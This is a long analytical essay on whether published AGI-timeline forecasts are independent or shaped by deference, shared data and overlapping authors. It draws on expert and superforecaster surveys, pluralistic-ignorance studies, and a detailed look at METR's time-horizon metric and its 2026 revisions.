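A survey like Clarke's relies on respondents to work out whom they have copied. It is easier to prevent copying for an hour while people make their forecasts. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had some of its staff each draw a curve showing how likely AGI was to have arrived by each year, without seeing anyone else's curve. The medians of the eight curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

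The median of those medians is 2034, and leaving out any one person would not change it. The mean is about 2041 because the two latest dates raise it.

Ord described the exercise in a December 2025 comment on a post by Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He had organised the exercise and was one of the people who had answered 2034. He cited the results to defend his former colleagues against Yudkowsky's charge that their timelines had been bad, which gave him a reason to mention this exercise rather than a less flattering one. But he was looking at the curves as he wrote, so the figures don't depend on an eight-year-old memory. A day earlier William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had recalled that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years away, or 2032. That is close to Ord's figure, but it supports only one of the eight.

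Because people drew their curves separately, a junior researcher couldn't see a senior colleague's answer and move closer to it, but earlier conversations could still have influenced what they drew. MacAskill remembered 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that advanced AI might be five years away. DeepMind's game-playing systems, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, had also alarmed people. He recalled that many others at the time expected AI in 10 to 20 years.

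Five of the eight medians fall between 2032 and 2035, inside that range. Three are exactly 2034, which isn't a round year that people would pick for convenience. That may be a coincidence, or the respondents, who worked in the same institute and had probably discussed the question, may have converged before anyone handed out the paper. The dates 2024, 2054 and 2079 are harder to explain by conformity, so any consensus in the building was probably loose.

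A second round would have made the exercise more informative. Ord could have shown everyone the curves, asked them to draw again, and measured how far each person moved and towards whom, as in the laboratory experiments on estimation.

Yudkowsky's post shows how easily an outsider can misjudge a group. He thought that in 2020 effective altruists at Open Philanthropy and in Oxford still centred on a median about 30 years away, in line with Cotra's report. But Ord's colleagues had a typical median of 17 years in 2017, and MacAskill's impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the report did. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra was forecasting AI that would speed up economic growth tenfold, as another commenter, Matthew Barnett, pointed out, and someone could expect AGI well before that. Yudkowsky was also asking whose beliefs decided where the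 money went, which eight curves can't show. Still, a group's best-known report may be a poor guide to what its members privately think.

### Misjudging one's own colleagues

Members can also be wrong about what their own group believes. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people in a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold a different one. Suppose eight people in an office of ten expect advanced AI in 2045, while the other two expect it in 2030 and bring it up every day at lunch. Each of the eight often hears about 2030, assumes that most of the others expect it then, and says nothing. A newcomer would also conclude that most of the office expects advanced AI in 2030.

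Unlike someone in an information cascade, Ana can keep her own forecast of 2045 and be wrong only about what her colleagues believe. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers suspected that the "received wisdom" in an academic field often reflects "what most people think most people think".

Researchers can look for pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they believe and what they think others believe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, did this with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. They analysed answers from 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing from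 five ranges such as 20–40%.

The biggest error was about scaling. One statement was that existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% did.

Part of that gap could come from the survey's method. Michael and colleagues turned each range into its midpoint, so random guesses would average 50%. People who had no idea what their colleagues thought would therefore seem to overestimate support for every unpopular opinion. But ignorance alone doesn't explain why respondents thought the scaling claim was more popular than three rival claims, such as that linguistic theory would be necessary for some important problems. At least half the respondents supported each of those three claims, and far fewer supported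 the scaling claim.

The same researchers guessed their colleagues' views on AGI accurately. Among them, 58% agreed that understanding AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% that recent work was a significant step towards it. Their guesses showed a similar split. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field know AGI is controversial. This is plausible, but the guesses are weak evidence for it, because random guesses would also have come out near the right answer.

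People who felt more confident about their guesses were not more accurate. The 5% who felt completely confident had the largest average error of any group, 20.9 percentage points, while those who felt slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5 points.

Nobody in that survey gave a date for AGI. People who doubt that current methods are enough probably tend to have longer timelines, but the two questions are separate. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. Its sample leaned towards Americans and Twitter users, and 37% of respondents had heard about it on Twitter, where enthusiasm for scaling may have been more visible than in the field as a whole.

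In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most of them recruited through LessWrong. The researchers rated how far they agreed that AGI would arrive within five years, and then how far they thought their community agreed. Most did not expect AGI that soon but wrongly thought that their colleagues generally did. They made a similar mistake about superintelligence. They guessed accurately which kinds of research their colleagues thought most promising, so they didn't misjudge their colleagues' views in general.

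This doesn't mean the researchers secretly had long timelines. Someone whose median was 2031 could reasonably decline to say AGI would arrive by spring 2029. The gap could also reflect who took the survey. Participants guessed the views of the whole alignment community, but Berg and colleagues compared those guesses with the respondents' own answers. If researchers with very short timelines were too busy for surveys, the guesses might have been more accurate than they looked.

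A survey of experts on "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, found an error in the other direction. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people how likely such systems were to exist by 2040, and what median answer they expected from experts of their own kind (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). More accurate guesses of the median earned more money.

| Group | People | Actual median | Average guess |
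|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 35% | 33.2% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 15% | 30.4% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

The AI experts underestimated their peers by 18 points, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). Digital minds researchers also guessed too low, but chance could more easily explain that gap (p = 0.14). The seven professional forecasters thought their peers were about twice as confident as they were, though seven people are too few to conclude much from.

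Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the underestimates. Participants may have thought they had special information, or that others were too cautious. They may not have allowed for the survey attracting people who expect digital minds soon. Or professional pressure may discourage people from saying digital minds could arrive soon, so that everybody underestimates how many colleagues think so. This last explanation would be pluralistic ignorance, but the survey results don't distinguish it from the others.

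The guesses in the table also vary much less than the groups' actual answers. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, while the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. Participants may have had a general idea of what sensible experts think about digital minds but known little about how their own group differed. If so, the philosophers guessed accurately mainly because their group happened to be near the middle.

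### What a wrong guess does to forecasts

People who conform follow what they think others believe, so these errors could move a group towards a date that hardly anyone in it privately expects. Suppose ten alignment researchers privately think 2040, and each believes that the other nine think 2032. If they all move their public forecasts a quarter of the way towards the supposed consensus, all ten will say 2038, two years earlier than any of them believes, even though none of them has learned anything new about AI.

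The error should shrink if the ten compare forecasts, because each will find that the other nine say 2038, not 2032 as she expected. It would last longer if they mostly heard from people outside the group. Researchers who had surveyed their colleagues in AI complained that the field's wide range of views was "currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025). Podcasts, conference stages and popular blogs could keep a false consensus going for years, because people with no strong view about 2032 rarely use them to say so.

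Alignment researchers who wanted to fit in would have had reason to state shorter timelines than they believed, while AI experts who wanted to fit in with their peers on the question of digital minds would have had reason to state longer ones.

The alignment survey is also evidence against complete conformity. Its participants generally thought their colleagues expected AGI within five years, but said they didn't expect it that soon themselves. They may still have deferred partially, for example by moving a forecast from 2045 to 2035. An anonymous survey also can't show how the same people talk at a conference. To find that out, someone would have to compare researchers' anonymous forecasts with the ones they give under their own names.

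Mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think may affect people's work even if their forecasts stay the same. Michael and colleagues worry that a young researcher will avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to dislike it. Misjudging others' timelines could have a similar effect. An alignment researcher who privately expects AGI in 15 years might drop a ten-year project because she thinks her grant reviewers all expect AGI in five, even though most of them would have been glad to fund it.

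## Did separate groups of forecasters move too?

If people shortened their timelines because they deferred to one community, people with little contact with it should have shortened theirs less, or later. Suppose Ana's sister Marta designs irrigation systems and has never heard of LessWrong. If Marta's forecast fell by ten years in the same months as Ana's, something other than Ana's colleagues probably caused both changes. If Marta's forecast stayed the same, deference would look like a better explanation for the change in Ana's, although Marta might have missed the news.

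Few people who know enough about AI to forecast it are as isolated as Marta. The nearest substitutes are large groups of people who write down their forecasts in private and mostly work outside the forums, safety organisations and laboratories where people discuss timelines every week. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute have both surveyed such groups more than once.

### Thousands of researchers answering alone

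AI Impacts has run its survey four times, with nearly identical questions. Each time it invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, assuming science continued without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

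| Survey round | Respondents | Venues | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts collected the answers for the last round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 date comes from Portfolio's Hungarian news report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

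AI researchers gave almost the same date for advanced AI in the summer of 2022 as in 2016, even though in between the safety community had its timelines scare of 2017, Cotra wrote her report, and forum users argued about when AGI would come. In a survey little more than a year later, their date was 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, and researchers could try them without asking anyone's opinion. So the timing fits shared evidence better than deference to the safety community, where people had been arguing for earlier dates long before 2022.

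But researchers were also less isolated in 2023 than a year earlier. Grace and colleagues list two widely signed open letters about AI safety and a shift in public awareness among the events of 2023. A researcher whose forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 might have been influenced by GPT-4, by the people who signed a letter, or by both.

Respondents answered in private, so they couldn't easily copy one another, and most had no published date to defend. They could still have read the same newspapers. Some had probably read about the survey itself, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the 2016 round became the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. A researcher who remembered that "AI researchers say 2061" might have stayed close to that date in 2022, which would make the long period of stability less impressive too.

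The wording of the question had a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and their answers put it 17 years away, in 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put it 34 years away, in 2057. That gap is wider than the whole shift since 2022. The wording didn't create the shift, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years, and even 34 years was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. But many respondents apparently had no settled forecast, and a year of excited headlines can probably change their answers easily.

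The same gap is evidence that respondents weren't just repeating a year they had heard. Someone who had picked up "50% by 2040" from a podcast could have given that answer under either wording. Respondents may still have absorbed a general feeling that AI was coming sooner.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. When AI Impacts asked when machines could perform every occupation, the 50% date was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so these dates ought to be close to the ones for HLMI, and Grace and colleagues could not say why they aren't. Researchers' forecasts moved earlier on both questions, but between 2022 and 2023 they moved by 48 years for occupations and 13 for HLMI. That gap is so large that neither figure is worth comparing closely with the shift in some other group.

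The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Between 2022 and 2023 their expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of the tasks were less than a decade away, so the wait for them had less room to shrink, but the wait for HLMI seems to have shrunk more even in proportion. It fell by 37%, from 38 years to 24. If a task was eight years away in 2022 and its date then moved a year earlier, it would be six years away in 2023, a fall of 25%. Researchers in 2023 could hardly avoid hearing dates for human-level AI, whereas tasks like folding laundry had no fashionable date. Other people's opinions might therefore explain part of the larger fall for HLMI. Researchers might also have learned more from ChatGPT about AI in general than about the narrower tasks.

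If researchers had been copying one another, their forecasts should also have bunched together. Grace and colleagues found a wide range of answers in both 2022 and 2023. They caution that the 2023 average is more precise because the sample was larger, not because the forecasts converged. Of 671 respondents asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about high-level machine intelligence, 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. Most evidently didn't feel they were following a consensus.

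AI Impacts surveyed a new sample each time, so a change in who answered could look like a change of opinion. Adding four venues in 2023 made no notable difference, according to Grace and colleagues. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, but even if their share had risen by 20 percentage points, the overall date would have moved by only about two years. Response rates, about 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, are a harder problem. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. That would bias every round, but it would distort the trend only if the people who stayed away changed between rounds. They may have, since AI was a much more heated subject in 2023 than in 2022.

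### Forty-nine people asked twice

One survey did follow the same people. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) wrote again to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 to usable earlier answers. In 2016, these 49 people had collectively given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. In 2019, with the same definition and style of question, they gave it a 50% chance by 2076, so the wait had grown from 46 years to 57.

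The shift was not statistically significant, and with 49 people it could easily be noise. But this group shows no sign of having shared the alarm of 2017, which came between their first and second answers. If the whole field had deferred strongly to worried safety researchers, the group's forecasts should have moved at least slightly towards earlier dates.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of 296 researchers, who gave a 50% chance by 2060. The 2016 answers gave 2058 when reanalysed in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues took the match as a sign of stability. However, the new sample was forecasting an easier goal. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 question covered every task. Researchers who gave an easier goal the same date may have become slightly more pessimistic, as the 49 seem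 to have done. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists the changed definition among the reasons that much of the 2019 data is hard to compare with its own.

Narrower forecasts moved the other way. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and the new sample in 2019 expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change. If so, researchers were revising their forecasts in response to progress in their own field, but didn't yet think that progress brought human-level AI any closer.

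Timelines had lengthened before 2020. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on human-level AI, the first from 1972. Most of the group forecasts they found fell between 2035 and 2050, but since 2016 most had fallen between 2040 and 2070. After 2020, dates moved earlier almost everywhere, so anyone who looks only at those years could conclude that forecasters only ever follow one another towards shorter timelines.

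### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes superforecasters, who are less involved in AI. None of them earned that title for their views on AGI. Murphy and colleagues explain that some earned it in Good Judgment Open, an online geopolitical forecasting tournament.

In spring 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both on the institute's strict definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI 16 months earlier, even though HLMI is in most ways the harder target, since it covers physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour. The experts and AI Impacts' respondents therefore don't appear to be repeating the same consensus date.

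The question's wording may explain some of that difference. Panellists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so one who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will be slow to accept it should give a later year. Such questions also confuse readers. According to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported an earlier question about panellists' future opinions and corrected the report after a reader pointed out the error.

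To show movement over time, the institute's 2026 update uses its question about AI's impact by 2040, which has a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' answers rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade", the credit-card level, in the first round to "technology of the century" in the second. The public's answers rose by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25.

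The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the AI experts. They had started lower, and the gap between the two groups' averages fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Partial deference to the experts would produce this pattern. The institute publishes its panel's forecasts, so a superforecaster could have looked up the experts' forecasts and moved closer to them.

Deference to the experts doesn't easily explain the rest of the superforecasters' answers, though. Their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts', and they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts say 2030. Forecasters who defer to experts wouldn't usually predict earlier dates than the experts do. The superforecasters could be deferring to other people, such as laboratory leaders, or responding more quickly to METR's chart, which both groups can read.

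The public, who expect the eight-hour tasks in 2037, behaved as Marta might. They had the least contact with AI forecasters and changed their forecasts the least. But they probably also paid the least attention to new models, so deference and common evidence explain the result equally well.

Forecasters disagreed about direction more than the averages show. Among those who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a level. In an information cascade, or even under strong herding, hardly anyone would have lowered their forecast.

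### Months of argument

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave participants many chances to defer to one another. It ran from June to October 2022 and involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. At the end they could read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, so experts and superforecasters on the same team had a reason to try to persuade each other.

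Hardly anyone was persuaded, even after months of debate and thousands of forecasts. The groups disagreed most about AI, and their views on it moved little closer. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster ended with 0.38%.

Superforecasters who believed in deferring to specialists would have moved a long way towards the experts' 3%, and experts who respected good track records would have moved towards the superforecasters' 0.38%. But superforecasters might resist deferring if they suspect that people become AI risk experts because they are already worried, and experts might object that skill at predicting elections doesn't help with forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet.

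The two groups also came from different social circles. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore brought people from that community together with people mostly from outside it, and the superforecasters kept their opinions.

The institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. After eight weeks of reading and discussion in 2023, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%.

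### Risk is a different question

Most of that disagreement was about danger, and a person can think AI is coming soon without thinking it is dangerous. The 22 people in the collaboration largely agreed that powerful AI would come, but disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%.

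Their disagreement about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that they formed their timelines independently, since all 22 could have taken the same timeline from one blog and still disagreed about the danger for eight weeks. Their agreement on timelines is equally weak evidence of herding, because two people who both say "very probably by 2100" may have median forecasts of 2035 and 2080.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of 25 leading researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed on timelines, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading laboratories.

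One question in the tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the median superforecaster gave about a 20% chance that he would by 2050. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2047, allowing for the chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The comparison is loose because the definitions and some of the forecasters differ, but superforecasters seem to have moved their timelines a good deal earlier since 2022.

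The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters heard months of argument from worried experts without changing their minds about the danger, but apparently forecast earlier dates once the products came out. If deference had been the main force, it should have changed their views during the tournament. However, the arguments they resisted were about risk, and they might have yielded more easily on dates.

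### One herd or several

Lasting disagreement between groups counts against the idea that everyone in AI follows the same few people. AI Impacts' respondents, the institute's experts and the superforecasters have given different dates for years, even though all of them can read the same essays. But this disagreement provides little evidence about herding inside each group. Suppose ten people in one office give dates from 2030 to 2050, ten people in another give dates from 2060 to 2080, and everyone moves halfway towards their own office's average. Both ranges shrink from 20 years to 10, while the averages stay at 2040 and 2070. An outsider who compares only the averages will miss this herding and may wrongly conclude that the people in both offices forecast independently.

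Anthropic might be an office where colleagues influence one another's forecasts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of its staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff's agreement could come from listening to one another, or from hiring, because people who expect little from AI have less reason to join. The staff may also have better evidence. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults. The survey measured both groups only once, so it can't show whether the staff's forecasts moved together, or in what order.

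Some well-known forecasters have moved together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks named individuals, most of whom shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024 and lengthened them in 2025. All who changed their forecasts between January and April 2026 shortened them. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, over an overlapping period, nearly as many people moved sharply down the impact scale as moved sharply up. The named forecasters may follow each other more closely than the panellists do. They may also follow AI more closely, and people usually publish a new date because something has happened.

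A more recent example comes from a single team, the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that all of the team's forecasters thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. Colleagues who read the same estimate in the same week could reach the same year without deferring to one another, but an outsider shouldn't count their forecasts as independent evidence.

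Herding inside groups can't be very strong everywhere. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The range of answers in AI Impacts' surveys has also stayed wide, though the respondents published at six large venues and hardly form one close-knit group.

In the AI Impacts series, researchers who mostly did not take part in the forums, and who answered in private, also moved their forecasts much earlier once the new models were out. A theory that forum users simply talked each other into shorter timelines would have to explain why thousands of people outside those discussions shortened theirs too. The series does not show how much of the forum users' shift was herding, however. Researchers moved 18 years earlier between 2022 and 2024, and Metaculus users moved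 about 37 years earlier between 2020 and early 2026. The 19-year difference is not a measure of herding, because the two groups were forecasting different things over different periods, and Metaculus users started from a later date and so had more room to move earlier. The researchers' 18-year shift may also include some herding.

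## The data, models and authors that published forecasts share

Two forecasters who have never heard of each other can make the same mistake if they use the same data. Suppose both extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons and conclude that AGI will arrive in 2032. Neither has deferred to anyone, and each could defend every step. But if METR has overestimated how fast the horizons are growing, both dates are too early. A reader who notices that they agree will then become more confident in a wrong answer.

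### Who built on what

According to Sarma and colleagues, Cotra's 2020 report projected when AI developers would have enough computing power to match a reference point such as the human brain, and put the median around 2050. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's "takeoff" model, which extended this approach by letting AI systems speed up AI research. That year, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch also based their forecasting model, the Direct Approach, on computing power, but left out the comparison with brains.

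Although these three forecasting models differ considerably, an error about computing power would probably affect all of them. The computing power that developers use to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If AGI needed a million times more computing power than today's models, fivefold annual growth would reach that level in just under nine years, and threefold growth in about twelve and a half. An unforeseen chip shortage that slowed growth from fivefold to threefold could therefore make all three forecasts about four years too early, and comparing them beforehand would not have revealed the error.

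Several more recent forecasts rely on METR. The scenario *AI 2027* came with a separate timelines forecast by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch, which extended METR's trend. The AI Futures Project calls that trend, despite its flaws, the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon paper, then simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters. According to METR, Kwa's version predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, sees a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. In *My AI Opinions* he cites METR's chart as part of his basic argument and says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project.

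In the table, bold type marks people who contributed to more than one of the forecasts.

| Forecast | People | Main inputs | Links to other forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community prediction | The site's users | Whatever each user chooses | Users can read all the others |
| Cotra's report, 2020 | Cotra | Computing power; estimates of the brain's capacity | Davidson's model extends its approach |
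| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | Davidson | Hardware costs; training efficiency; how readily AI can replace researchers | Extends Cotra's approach |
| Epoch's Direct Approach, 2023 | Barnett, Besiroglu | Computing power | Drops Cotra's comparison with brains |
| METR's time-horizon paper, 2025 | **Kwa** and colleagues | METR's tasks | Supplies data for the four forecasts below |
| *AI 2027* and its timelines forecast, 2025 | **Kokotajlo**, **Lifland**, **Alexander**, Larsen, Dean, Jurkovic, FutureSearch | METR's time horizons; another benchmark; the forecasters' judgement | Timelines forecast extends METR's trend |
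| AI Futures Project's updates, 2026 | **Kokotajlo**, **Lifland**, Halstead | METR's time horizons; later also revenue and engineers' speed | METR's trend; checks progress against *AI 2027* |
| Kwa's simpler model, 2026 | **Kwa** | Eight parameters | The AI Futures Project's model |
| Alexander's timelines | **Alexander** | METR's chart; his own judgement | Mostly defers to the AI Futures Project |

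METR's measurements went into the AI Futures Project's model, which a METR researcher then used for his own forecast. METR's trend, Kokotajlo's mid-2028, Kwa's 2032 and Alexander's 2034 are therefore not four independent opinions. The dates differ partly because the milestones do, so the spread doesn't show that the forecasts are independent.

People also move between the groups. Jurkovic has since reported time-horizon measurements for METR. Cotra, whom forum users named most often when Clarke asked whom they deferred to, now works there too. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she ranks METR's software benchmarks among the hardest and best available, and says the software forecasts she made in January felt much too conservative a month later. Working with the data probably makes her a better forecaster, since she can learn the weaknesses of the tasks, but it also means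 her forecasts and METR's figures are no longer independent evidence.

Reviews of forecasts add to the overlap that already exists among the forecasts they collect. Sarma and colleagues cover forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo, and thank both for feedback on the report. They cite a review by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, for the claim that forecasting markets have moved to earlier dates. They also mention an "independent" European assessment that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, but that assessment covered the same evidence, and RAND published both reports.

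### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI models about 230 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that would take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It has timed people on some of the tasks and estimated the length of the rest. A model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

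p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 1 hour and 11 minutes. Those figures are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

One curve covers tasks of every length, so failures on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this record was better than the real one. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could drop more steeply.

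The highest values also depend on very few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that 31 of the suite's 228 tasks are eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. In a reply under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors said the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. This was reasonable when the best models could manage only one-hour tasks, but the suite now has few tasks long enough to measure the best models.

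When METR left out the 34 tasks whose details are public, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Anyone who based a forecast on the 12-hour figure was relying heavily on those five tasks, perhaps without knowing it.

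However, an error of that size would not move a forecast very far. Going from 7 hours and 11 minutes to 12 hours takes about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months if horizons double every four months. Errors in the growth rate are more serious because they build up with every doubling. Writing for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors considers the long-run growth rate much more important than any one model's horizon, but also passes on a colleague's warning that METR has not measured how long humans take on most of the longer tasks. If METR has misjudged the length of those tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, and everyone who extended the faster trend would share that error.

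### Two revisions in early 2026

METR changed its figures twice in early 2026, which gives outsiders a rough test of who depends on them. In January it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours and 18 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes, and the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. Growth looked faster because older models now had shorter horizons and newer ones had longer horizons, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

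In April the AI Futures Project listed the new suite first among its reasons for shortening its timelines. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, and Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revision had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a similar amount, from 5.4 months to 4.3.

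Besides the new suite, the group cited further analysis of its own and the results of newly released models, which had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo had thought the automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The group did not say how much each change contributed, but the shorter doubling time probably mattered more than the lower requirement. As a rough calculation, if the 80% horizon is one hour today and the automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 11 times. That would take about five years at 5.5 months per doubling, and three years and eight months at 4 months per doubling. Requiring three years instead of one would add only about six months at the faster rate. The group's model also lets AI speed up its own development, so its exact figures would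 differ.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The AI Futures Project does not mention the correction among the reasons for its April update. One might suspect that forecasters notice revisions that favour short timelines and ignore the rest.

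But the correction gave the group little reason to lengthen its timelines. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks at Kokotajlo's rate. The group also sets its requirement in terms of the 80% horizon, which the mistake had understated, so the correction moved current models slightly closer to the requirement. It raised the 80% horizons of older models by more than those of current ones, which makes growth look a little slower and so suggests longer timelines. The group may also have been using the corrected figures by April without thinking them worth mentioning.

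Other readers treated METR's January revision as evidence about AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and took this as a hint that the median time to AGI was three years. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 110 days. METR's old task suite had already shown a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, so most of the apparent acceleration was present before METR changed any tasks.

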